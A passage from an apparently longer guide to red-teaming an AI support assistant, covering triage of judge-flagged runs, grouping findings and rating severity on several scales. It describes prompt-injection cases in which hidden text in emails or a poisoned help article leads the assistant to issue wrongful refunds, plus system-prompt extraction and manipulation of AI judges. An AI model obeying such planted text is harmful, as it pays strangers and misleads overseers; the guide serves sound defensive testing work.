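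How long to explore is a matter of judgment, but a sensible rule is to continue until the testers have tried every planned route, adapted each promising attack several times, and gone a day or two without learning anything new about the system. If time runs out first, the report should say so and list the remaining work.

A reader can often tell from the records that testing stopped too early. If the testers were still finding new weaknesses on the last day, there are probably more to find. Another sign is a scenario whose attacks were never refined, or one that received 12 runs when 60 were planned. In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* experiment, a team that stopped after the first round would have missed more than half of the successes achieved by the tenth. Testers can check for this by plotting successes against rounds of improvement, and should keep going while the line is still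 rising.

### Cleaning up

In step 10 of the institute's guide, the testers tell the system's managers and the IT and security departments that the attacks have finished, because any suspicious email that arrives afterwards may be a real attack.

Staff may not have acted on the testers' request to close temporary accounts and restore the defences that were relaxed for testing, so the retailer should check each item. Someone should revoke the test access key, remove the poisoned article from both the help pages and the search index, and then ask the assistant an ordinary question about refunds to see whether it gives the correct rule. They should also look for test emails still in a queue, which could trigger a refund attempt after everyone has left.

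Before any of this, the testers should save the run records and a copy of the staging system as it was during the tests. Both need restricted access because they contain working attacks. Without them, it will be hard to tell later whether a fix worked or the environment had changed.

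## Triage of the results

In our invented example, the retailer's testers now have 300 run records, 41 of which the judge has flagged as successful attacks. Triage turns these flags into a short list of findings that people can rate and fix. The team decides what happened and why, and leaves severity for the rating phase, because doing both at once tends to make both judgments less reliable. Someone who has already called a result critical will be reluctant to drop it when the payment record turns out to be empty, and a reviewer who thinks leaked system prompts are trivial may dismiss them without looking.

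The team has seven questions to answer:

1. Is the result real?
2. Does it recur?
3. Is it in scope?
4. Is it a security weakness or another kind of failure?
5. Which results share a cause?
6. Who owns the cause?
7. Does anyone need to know today?

The last question comes up as soon as a result looks real, and the team can answer it without a finished severity rating.

### Checking what the judge flagged

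The judge is a language model that reads each email and the assistant's reply. A human reviewer checks every flagged run against the success condition in the scope and against the full record, including the entries in the dummy payment system.

| Scenario | Runs | Flagged | Rejected by the reviewer | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund | 60 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Leaked customer record | 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
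| System prompt | 60 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Poisoned help article | 60 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Exhausted budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 41 | 9 | 32 |

In the three rejected refund runs, the assistant wrote that the money was on its way, but the payment system had recorded no refund. In the five rejected leak runs, it gave an address or order number that matched no synthetic customer. The rejected prompt run contained a convincing list of instructions but not the planted marker. The judge made all nine errors because it was given only the assistant's words.

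The review lowers the measured refund rate from 25% to 20% (12 of 60), with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. The leak rate falls from 8% to zero, which matters much more in deciding whether to launch.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) offers a useful rule for this kind of review, which is to analyse the result of an attack and ignore the input. Yang, Zheng and colleagues give this instruction to the auditing model in AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's open-source framework for testing agents, which they built. The auditor wrote the hostile input itself, so neither the input nor a reply that merely repeats it shows that the attack worked. Where possible, they plant a token that can appear in the reply only if the attack worked, which serves the same purpose as the retailer's markers.

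Sorting the judge's mistakes by type can also show what to change in its instructions. For *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks that bias AI assistants through social media content, five authors checked 5,160 verdicts by hand and agreed with 94.2% of them. Of the 301 errors, 265 were neutral answers that the judge had labelled as taking a side, often because the answer was hedged. The retailer's team can give its judge the payment records and the list of markers, then rerun the judge on the saved records without sending another email.

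### Why a second judge may not help

When real successes are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks work, and the judge catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the failed attacks. It will flag about 60 attacks, and only one in six will be a real success.

One remedy is to have a second judge check everything the first one flags. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, derive how much this can help. A judge's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags real successes divided by the rate at which it flags failures, so it is 100/5, or 20, in this example. If two such judges make independent errors, their ratios multiply to 400. The second judge would leave the 10 real successes and two or three false alarms, so about 80% of the remaining flags would be right. But if it makes the same mistakes as the first, all the false alarms remain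 and the share of correct flags stays at one in six.

There is good evidence that this problem occurs in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models and collected 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts and its description of the scores both support the 22% figure.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average these did only slightly better than chance.

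The judges may still be useful on ordinary output despite this result, because the test left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, which would have included the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The target models were also fairly old. But during triage, a second judge receives only outputs that have already been flagged, and a judge that performs at chance on those has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds no information.

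The design of some attacks makes false positives from the judge more likely. One method in the study sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the output that the judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, it will often find an output that the judge wrongly flags before it finds one that is really harmful. The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. For the refund scenario, the corrected rate is 25% times 12/15, or 20%. The correction can only lower a rate, because it doesn't count successes that the judge missed.

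Teams can also use a panel of judges. In *AdversaBench* (2026), three judges vote on each suspected failure and a fourth settles disagreements. According to the paper, a team with a single judge cannot tell whether that judge is too lenient and missing real failures, or too strict and inflating their number. A panel makes disagreements visible, though its judges can still all agree on the wrong verdict.

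A model used as a judge also reads hostile text, which can manipulate it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attack methods on 12 judge models, which found them broadly vulnerable to manipulation. Changing only the judge's prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The retailer's judge reads the same hidden instructions as the assistant, and one of them might lead it to report the run as harmless. The team should therefore use the payment record to assess refund cases and keep the judge for cases that require interpreting the wording.

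### Looking for missed successes

Reviewing only the flagged runs cannot reveal a success that the judge missed. The retailer's reviewer therefore also reads 40 of the 259 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and finds no misses.

This suggests that the judge isn't badly broken, but a sample of 40 is too small to show that it is reliable. By the formula for attacks that never succeed, 40 clean runs are still consistent with a miss rate of about 7%, or some 18 missed successes among the 259. The upper bound for any single scenario is higher, at 31% if the reviewer took eight unflagged runs from each.

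A short script can compare all 60 refund runs with the payment records and search every reply for the planted markers. People can then focus on finding leaks the search might miss, such as a translated or encoded system prompt.

The leak scenario's bound of about 4.9% assumes no successes in 60 runs, including the 55 that the judge never flagged, so somebody has to search those 55 replies as well. The team then records the leak as "not shown, below about 4.9%" rather than "secure".

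*SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, offers a good model for checking a judge. It sampled 100 runs at random across all test settings, regardless of outcome, and hid the judge's verdicts from the human reviewers. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96 runs, and in the other four the judge wrongly reported a success. The paper reports no evidence of systematic disagreement (p = 0.125), but with four disagreements its statistical test cannot produce a lower p-value, even when all four are in the same direction, as they were here. The results are more naturally read as a slight tendency to over-report successes.

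A high percentage of agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. If the retailer's judge had never flagged anything, it would still have agreed with the reviewer on 268 of the 300 runs, or 89%, assuming there were no missed successes. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero. *AdversaBench* reports high agreement and a kappa near zero in the opposite case, where most of the results are failures by the model. Reports of a judge's accuracy should therefore give its false alarms and misses separately.

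Sometimes a judge returns no verdict, perhaps because the reply is garbled or the judge refuses to read it. Many tools would count this as a failed attack. Noumi and colleagues argue that this distorts every later figure, and does so for the most evasive and most severe responses. The team should label such runs "not judged" and have a person read all of them.

### Recurrence, scope and kind of failure

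The counted runs already show that the confirmed attacks recur, but a tester may have seen an exploratory success only once, at the end of a long session. Someone should restore the test data, repeat that attack unchanged, and then repeat it with a control email that omits the hostile text. If the control email also produces an undeserved refund, the cause is probably an ordinary mistake in the refund rules. An attack that succeeds once in 20 attempts stays on the list with that count.

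All 32 confirmed runs are in scope. If testers had noticed an out-of-scope weakness, they would have passed their notes to whoever is responsible, without trying to confirm it.

Whether a failure is a security weakness depends on what an attacker gains. The three promised refunds and five invented addresses don't meet the scope's definition of success, so they go to the head of customer service as reliability problems. An invented address could look like a stranger's and lead to a complaint, but nobody's data leaked, and tighter access controls wouldn't prevent such replies.

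### From 32 runs to three findings

Two separate mistakes made the wrongful refunds possible. The assistant obeyed text in a stranger's email, and the refund service then paid without checking whether the recipient was entitled to the money. Grouping the results by outcome, with one entry each for refunds, the help article and the system prompt, would be easiest, but it would hide these separate causes. Someone who saw only "wrongful refund" might reword the system prompt, watch the rate fall and close the entry without fixing the refund service.

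| Finding | Supporting runs | Owner of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Untrusted text is obeyed | 18 (12 refund, 6 help article) | The team that builds the assistant, with the provider responsible for the model |
| F2: The refund service does not check who is paid | The same 12 refund runs | The engineer who built the refund tool |
| F3: The system prompt is readable | 14 | The team that builds the assistant |

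The run counts add up to 44 because the 12 refund runs support two findings. The report should include this explanation so that careful readers don't mistake the total for a counting error.

F2 needs separate evidence because the refund runs alone do not show what the service checks. The testers bypass the model and send a request directly to the refund service for a synthetic customer who is owed nothing. The service pays, which confirms the cause. If a live system uses the same service, the testers should report F2 by telephone that day.

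The grouping in F1 is more debatable. The team puts the email runs and the six article runs in one finding because in both scenarios the assistant gives text more authority than its source warrants. The assistant is supposed to rely on help articles, so the article runs could also be read as showing only that too many employees can edit them. The team notes the editing rights as a contributing cause. It lists both routes in the finding because a filter on incoming email could block the email route and leave the article route open.

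The team can test a grouping by naming a change that should stop every run in the group. If nobody can think of one, the group probably contains several causes. If the same change would stop two groups, they may belong together. This test is harder to apply to prompt injection, which has no complete fix, but the team can still ask whether a change that weakens one route should also weaken the other.

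### How automated auditors filter their results

Automated auditors produce far more candidate findings than a team can read, so their designers build triage into the tools. AI-Infra-Guard removes false positives in a separate review stage before it writes the report. Yang and colleagues call over-reporting the dominant failure of auditors built on language models, so they devote a large part of the instructions for each type of flaw to when not to report it.

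The published precision figures cover only the framework's scanner for "skills", which are add-on packages that users install in an agent. Depending on the underlying model, 93% to 99% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it raised false alarms on 1% to 19% of harmless skills. The same developers produced the scanner and the benchmark. The published rates imply that about 70% of the benchmark cases were bad. In a marketplace where 5% of skills were bad, only about 44% of the top-ranked version's alarms would be correct, compared with 97% on the benchmark, if its error rates stayed the same. The version with the fewest false alarms would be correct in about 81% of its alarms, but it misses more bad skills.

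*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool that filters results by confidence instead. The tool reads an agent's code and configuration without running the agent, merges duplicate reports, and gives each result a score between 0 and 1. It suppresses anything below 0.30 as a likely false positive. On the developers' own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms, a precision of 87%.

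The scoring rules show how such a filter could hide a real flaw. A result in a function that the model can call starts with a score of 0.90. If the code appears to clean or check its input, the tool multiplies the score by 0.20, and the result is hidden because 0.18 is too low. Python's `isinstance()` counts as a check, but it can confirm only the input's type, for instance that it is text, and a hostile instruction is also text. A team that uses this tool should therefore sample the suppressed results, just as it samples the runs that a judge didn't flag.

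In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) test candidate vulnerabilities by attacking the system. Their tool flagged 535 components with possible weaknesses in five open-source coding agents, then traced routes from inputs that an attacker controls to dangerous operations. It dropped routes contained in longer ones and merged those with the same entry point, operation and weaknesses, which left 70. The tool then attacked each route, using success conditions set beforehand. Security experts reviewed the results and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, or 63% of the routes.

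The other 26 routes may still be real weaknesses, because an attack can fail even when the weakness is real. The tool found 15 of 20 known flaws in the agent OpenClaw and raised no false alarms. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered in the five coding agents.

Lv and colleagues also ran Agent Audit on Langflow, a program for building agents, and manual review confirmed none of its results. Some were dummy keys in test files, which it had reported as exposed passwords. AgentLens, the rival tool they were promoting, found 11 vulnerabilities in the same program. Even allowing for their interest in the outcome, the gap between Agent Audit's 87% precision on a benchmark and its results on Langflow is a good reason to distrust a benchmark result until the tool has run on the system in question.

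Their merging rule would also divide the retailer's results differently. F1 would become two routes because email and help articles are separate entry points, while F1 and F2 would be two weaknesses on the refund route. Both ways of grouping are reasonable, so the number of findings depends partly on how people count, and a report with 30 findings may describe a safer system than one with three.

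### When the cause is in someone else's model

The retailer can repair the refund service but cannot retrain the provider's model. To get the provider to act on F1, it needs to know what kind of report the provider accepts. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors' public policies on reports of security flaws. They found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related problems.

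Those 48 vendors disagree about what counts. The table shows how often their policies accept or exclude some common types of problem.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
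| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but vendors clearly accept reports that someone gained access to data or did something without permission readily, and are much less willing to accept reports that describe only what the model wrote. Their most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors), that the model was behaving as expected (seven), and that nobody could reproduce it consistently (five). Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix such problems directly.

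Piao and colleagues classify another 115 vendors as silent because their policies neither include nor exclude AI problems. A silent vendor may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Others route AI reports to a separate channel that offers no reward. The study's data end in August 2025, when many vendors were revising their policies, so the retailer should read its provider's current policy.

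The retailer should describe F1 to the provider by its outcome, stating that text hidden in an email caused the model to request a payment in 12 of 60 runs. The report should name the model version and settings and include the complete inputs, outputs and control runs. If the retailer reports only that the model is vulnerable to prompt injection, the provider may reply that this is already known. One policy in the study accepts certain AI reports only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data, and the refund runs come close to meeting that condition. The 14 runs behind F3 probably would not interest the provider, since the retailer wrote the prompt and several vendors explicitly exclude prompt extraction.

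The provider may still reply, correctly, that the retailer chose to connect its model to a payment tool. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the provider or tell researchers which model they use and where to report problems with it. Forwarding a report doesn't transfer the risk, so the team that builds the assistant still owns F1 while the provider considers it, and even if the provider rejects it.

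If the component's maker has no dedicated address for security reports, the retailer should first look for another private route, such as a maintainer's address or a general security contact. *MEMORY Wins All* found no dedicated address for its report about OpenClaw and used the project's public issue tracker, where attackers can also read it. The retailer should leave working attack emails out of anything it posts publicly.

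## Rating severity

The retailer's team now has to decide how severe its three findings are. In F1 the assistant obeys text from strangers, in F2 the refund service doesn't check who gets paid, and in F3 the system prompt is readable. Priority depends on severity, but also on urgency and the cost of the fix. If F3 takes five minutes to fix, the team may sensibly fix it first, but that doesn't make it severe. A team that confuses severity with priority may rate a serious weakness as mild because the repair is expensive, and later readers will assume the rating is accurate.

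The team can choose among several published scales, which give the same findings quite different ratings.

### Likelihood times impact

The simplest method scores likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. For STRIDE-AI, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz score each from 1 to 5. Likelihood is 1 if an attack needs significant resources and no public tool exists for it, as with poisoning a model's weights. It is 5 if automated tools let someone with minimal expertise carry out the attack, as with typing a hostile instruction straight into a chat. Impact ranges from 1, a negligible loss of quality, to 5, a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data or a full bypass of the model's safety rules. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

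The retailer's team first rates the refund attack, which combines F1 and F2. It chooses 4 for likelihood, because anyone can send such an email but has to find wording that works. It also chooses 4 for impact, because a stranger can repeat the attack but gets at most 200 euros each time. The product is 16, which is high. For F3, the team chooses 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, because the prompt is easy to extract but contains nothing the owner listed as confidential. The product is 5, which is low.

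The paper describes only the two ends of each scale, so both 4s are judgments. "Likelihood" also seems to change its meaning in the paper's case study. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz first scored the email attack 4 × 5 = 20, then 2 × 5 = 10 after their fixes cut its success rate from 80% to 15%. The attack still needed the same tools and much the same expertise, so they must have based the lower likelihood on the success rate. If a 15% success rate is rated 2, the retailer's 20% should hardly be rated 4, and the refund attack would drop to 2 × 4 = 8, or medium. The retailer's team rates the effort an attacker needs, which is closer to the written definition, and should say so next to the score.

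The threshold for the critical band is also inconsistent. The paper's text starts the band at 20, but the caption of its scoring matrix starts it above 20. The case study scored exactly 20, so it is critical only under the text's definition.

### CVSS 4.0

Most of the software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains. Its scores run from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023.

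The rater begins with the Base metrics, which cover how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, which privileges it needs, and whether anyone besides the attacker must act. The rater then judges the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, unlike version 3.1, has the rater judge losses in the vulnerable system separately from those in other systems connected to it. It also adds a metric, Attack Requirements, for special conditions that must hold for the attack to work, and replaces the scoring formula with a lookup table built from experts' comparisons of vulnerabilities.

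FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that a Base score describes the worst case on any system. It strongly recommends adding Threat metrics, which reflect whether anyone is exploiting the weakness, and Environmental metrics, which reflect the organisation's circumstances. FIRST labels a score CVSS-B if it uses only the Base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it uses all three groups, so a report that gives only "CVSS 8.7" doesn't show which metrics were used.

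CVSS can score prompt injection when the attack does ordinary damage. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) cites a flaw rated 9.3 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Like the refund attack, it required no click from the victim.

To score the refund attack, the retailer's rater notes that the attacker works over the internet, without privileges or help from an employee. It is harder to judge how much integrity the refund service loses. The Base score is 8.7 if wrongful payments count as a high loss, and 6.9 if they count as a low loss because the attacker can't exceed 200 euros or change any other record. Both views are reasonable, but they put the attack in different bands.

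F3's Base score varies even more. It is 0 if the prompt contains nothing confidential, but 6.9 if the rater counts any leaked instruction as a small loss of confidentiality. The second score is the same as the lower score for an attack that takes the retailer's money.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 Base score and raises it according to what the agent can do, on the reasoning that the same flaw does more damage in a system that plans, uses tools and acts without approval. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest, and Ken Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates it to 19 March. The rater scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column gives the retailer's invented scores.

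| Factor | What earns a high score | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | It has broad and powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language triggers its actions | 1 |
| Context | Wide-ranging data about its surroundings drives its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to different actions | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
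| Persistence | It remembers earlier sessions | 0 |
| Identity | It can change roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It depends on other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its own prompts, tools or code | 0 |

The factors add up to 4.5. With *C* as the CVSS score, *F* as the sum of the factors, *T* as the threat multiplier and *M* as the mitigation factor, the calculation is:

Uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*

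AIVSS = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working attack exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if mitigation is weak or absent, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong. The bands are the same as in CVSS.

For the refund attack, a base score of 8.7 gets an uplift of 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 0.57. The final score is 9.3, which is critical. A base score of 6.9 gives a final score of 8.3, which is high.

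The formula works badly for F3. If the rater gives it a CVSS score of 0 because the leak does no harm, the uplift is 10 × 0.45 × 0.97, so F3 gets 4.4, or medium, even though there is no harm to amplify. A rater could avoid this by counting only the factors that matter to a leaked prompt, but OWASP's rubric defines the factors as properties of the agent. It would be more sensible not to add the uplift when the CVSS score is 0.

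The mitigation factor also needs care, because no finding with partial mitigation can exceed 8.3. The choice between "weak" and "partial" therefore determines whether a finding can be rated critical. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, yet strong mitigation would reduce the refund attack from 9.3 to 6.2, below its CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

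### Microsoft's table

Microsoft's Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems is a table with no arithmetic. For prompt injection, the rater looks up what the attacker gains:

| What the attacker gains | Rating |
|---|---|
| Another user's data, or privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no click | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| Influence over what the model writes | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |

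The severity of a data extraction attack depends on how confidential the data is. Copying a highly confidential model through its answers is rated critical, while copying a public one is rated low. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope, no matter how confidential the prompt is.

The refund attack is probably critical by this table. It needs no click, and the assistant uses a privilege that belongs to the retailer, although the row was written with other users' accounts in mind. F3 gets no rating. That default makes sense for a company that treats its prompts as public, but a retailer whose prompt reveals which refunds aren't reviewed shouldn't adopt it.

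### Decision trees

In a decision tree, the rater answers a series of questions that lead to an action. The best-known one in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *What's New in SSVC* distinguishes it from systems that rate technical severity, because SSVC rates the risk to a particular organisation and so produces priorities.

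CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, its own version for US public bodies and critical infrastructure, lists five inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the weakness, its technical impact, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much essential services depend on the affected system, and the effect on public well-being. The four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The CyberWire's *CISA releases Stakeholder Specific Vulnerability Categorization SSVC* reports that Track requires no action yet, and that CISA recommends a fix within the usual update schedule. For Act, CISA wants senior leaders involved and a fix as soon as possible.

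The refund attack would probably be rated Track, since nobody is exploiting an assistant that hasn't launched and a few wrongful refunds don't threaten public well-being. That rating is a fair answer to CISA's question, but it doesn't help the retailer with its own. The retailer could write its own decision tree, starting with whether a stranger can carry out the attack and whether the attack moves money. OWASP's AIVSS team is working on an SSVC tree for agents to accompany its scores.

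### The same findings on five scales

| Scale | Refund attack (F1 with F2) | F3 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood times impact | 16, high | 5, low |
| CVSS 4.0, Base only | 8.7, high, or 6.9, medium | 0, none, or 6.9, medium |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 9.3, critical, or 8.3, high | 4.4, medium, or 8.3, high |
| Microsoft's AI table | Critical | Not in scope |
| CISA's tree | Probably Track | Track |

The team should choose its severity scale before it has results, because otherwise someone could pick a respectable scale that plays down the refund attack or makes F3 look alarming. The report should give the scale's name and version. For the support assistant, likelihood times impact is good enough if the head of customer service agrees beforehand on what each level means in euros and customers affected. The engineer who owns F2 may also want a CVSS score if other companies use the same refund software, because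 their security teams will expect one.

### When a chain counts as one finding

F1 and F2 both look medium when rated separately. Without F2, the assistant would still obey strangers and repeat false rules from a poisoned help article, but it could not pay anyone who wasn't entitled to a refund, so the team gives F1 4 × 2 = 8. If only the retailer's own systems can reach the refund service, an attacker would have to break into the network to exploit F2 alone, so F2 gets 2 × 4 = 8. Together they rate high, because F1 lets a stranger exploit F2 without breaking into the network.

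The team can't calculate the chain's score from the two separate scores. It has to consider the whole attack and judge how difficult the hardest remaining step is. With both weaknesses present, that step is writing a persuasive email.

Microsoft's severity classification for Windows covers a related case, in which a flaw can do more serious damage in combination with something the product does by design. Microsoft rates such a flaw by the more serious damage. The rule suits agents well because they are designed to take actions. If the assistant were allowed to grant goodwill refunds at its own discretion, F1 would deserve its higher rating even without F2, because paying out would then be by design.

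A chain should get a joint rating when tests show that one attacker can complete every step in a single attack, as the 12 confirmed refund runs did. If nobody has carried out the whole chain, the team should record it as a possibility to test, because almost any two weaknesses look dangerous together in theory. The report should keep the separate ratings too, partly because different people own F1 and F2, and partly because the ratings show what will remain if the retailer repairs only one. For example, F1's poisoned-article route is only a content issue under Microsoft's AI table, and F2 belongs in Microsoft's separate classification for ordinary online services.

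### A success rate of 1% or 50%

None of these scales takes a measured attack success rate as an input. In CVSS 4.0, the Attack Requirements metric covers conditions such as a race condition that the attacker may have to try many times to exploit. Treating the model's variability as such a condition would lower the refund attack's score from 8.7 to 8.2, whether the attack succeeds 1% or 50% of the time.

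AIVSS moves the score in the wrong direction, because its non-determinism factor raises it when an agent's behaviour varies. If the assistant always obeyed the hidden instruction, by a fixed rule, that factor would be 0 and the refund attack would score 8.0 instead of 8.3 (starting from the lower CVSS score). The factor has some justification, since unpredictable agents are harder to defend, but it shouldn't make a reliable attack score lower than an unreliable one.

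How much the success rate affects severity depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a stranger sends the retailer 100 emails and nobody notices. At a 1% success rate, the stranger can expect one refund, worth at most 200 euros. At the retailer's measured rate of 20%, the stranger can expect about 20 refunds, worth up to 4,000 euros, and at 50%, about 50 refunds, worth up to 10,000 euros. Each success adds to the loss, so a lower rate makes the problem less severe here.

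A low success rate is less reassuring if one success does all the damage, for instance by exposing every customer's record. An attacker with enough attempts will probably get that one success even at a rate of 1%. If retrying is easy, such an attack deserves nearly the same rating as one that works half the time. If the system locks an account after one suspicious email, the attacker's overall chance of success may be only 1%.

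Alongside the severity, the report should give the attack's success rate, what each attempt costs, how many attempts an attacker gets, and whether failures set off an alarm. A fixed rule such as "below 5% is low" would badly underrate an attack that rarely succeeds but compromises the customer database.

### Bypasses without consequences

Suppose a customer persuades the assistant to swear, and only that customer sees the reply. The attack harms nobody, but a rater who took STRIDE-AI's scales literally could call it a full safety bypass, with an impact of 5, achieved through direct prompt injection, with a likelihood of 5. Multiplying the two gives 25, the highest possible score.

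Microsoft takes nearly the opposite position. In its table, the severity of a manipulated response "depends on the resulting security impact". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that being able to inject part of a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. The injected text has to change the model's behaviour substantially, and the severity then depends on how the product uses the response. If only the attacker sees the response, the case is out of scope, though Microsoft still wants people to report it as an ordinary bug.

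Microsoft's rule is better for the support assistant. When the model breaks one of its own rules, the retailer learns something about the model, but the harm comes from what the rest of the system does with the output. Microsoft also benefits from its rule, which limits the number of reports it has to treat as security problems. The rule works less well when the output is itself dangerous. If someone gets a model to write working malware, they may be the only person who sees the reply, but the malware will affect other people too.

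### Harmful content

CVSS has no good way to rate harmful output such as hateful language. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) separates two kinds of finding. If a chatbot reveals another customer's order, that is a loss of confidentiality and CVSS applies. If it produces hateful language on request, the system has lost no confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a CVSS score would mean very little. Version 4.0 has an optional Safety metric, but Barlow points out that it concerns physical injury caused by someone exploiting a technical flaw.

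Barlow recommends that each organisation write its own severity table, based on the kind of harm, who would see it and the worst case for that business. For example, hateful language in the marketing of a children's book is worse than the same words on an internal page. She also wants the rating to ignore how clever the attack was. Barlow works for Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes and designs such tables for its clients, so her employer gains if customers agree. Her distinction still holds up, because a metric for data loss can't measure offence. However, custom tables mean that two companies' ratings can't be compared.

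*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a more specific method for rating cyber misuse, used by Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients. The topic alone is a poor guide to severity here, because defenders and attackers ask for the same tools. Scale's graders therefore give each conversation two scores. The first is for the request, and graders read the prompt before the response because seeing the response would affect how malicious the prompt looks. The second is for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, judged by what the user would still have to do. A user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

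The two scores together give a severity of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide before it fails. If the model provides a working scanner for security flaws, the finding is medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't disguise a request for a tool by splitting it into three harmless-looking parts. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, which is useful because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

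In September 2026 the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged whether each response was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A model with openly available weights did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

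These percentages count violations but don't measure their severity, so a model with a few P0 failures could be more dangerous than one with many P2 failures. Each test also used a single prompt, so the results can't show whether a model would provide a tool piece by piece over several prompts.

The score also depends partly on what the user chooses to reveal. Oathout and colleagues tell graders to ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester, and score what the prompt asks for. But an attacker who leaves out the victim's name can get the same scanner while lowering the finding from critical to medium. That is fair for judging whether a model behaved sensibly given what it knew, but the second score matters more for estimating how much harm could follow.

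### What multiplication does to ranks

The numbers on a five-point scale are ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ranks treats them as measured quantities, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

A very difficult attack that would expose every customer's personal data, with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is low. A fairly difficult attack with moderate consequences scores 2 × 3 = 6, which is medium. Relabeling the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps them in the same order, but the first attack then scores 1 × 16 = 16 and the second 2 × 4 = 8. The ranking of the two attacks reverses even though the assessment of each is the same.

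On STRIDE-AI's scales, the difficult data leak also gets the same score as F3, though most executives would want to hear about only one of them. A better approach is to draw a grid of all 25 combinations and have people decide the rating in each square. This is no more scientific than multiplying, but it means someone has chosen each rating deliberately. They might agree, for instance, that an impact of 5 is never low.

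Critics of CVSS version 3 similarly complained that its formula had no empirical or theoretical justification, as Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) recount in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. One of these critics, Spring, later helped develop SSVC.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores only rank severity, so users shouldn't average them or treat 9.4 and 9.7 as different. But the AIVSS formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. OWASP also tells users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses a band boundary, although that gap is 0.4 points and the one it tells them to ignore is 0.3.

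### How much raters disagree

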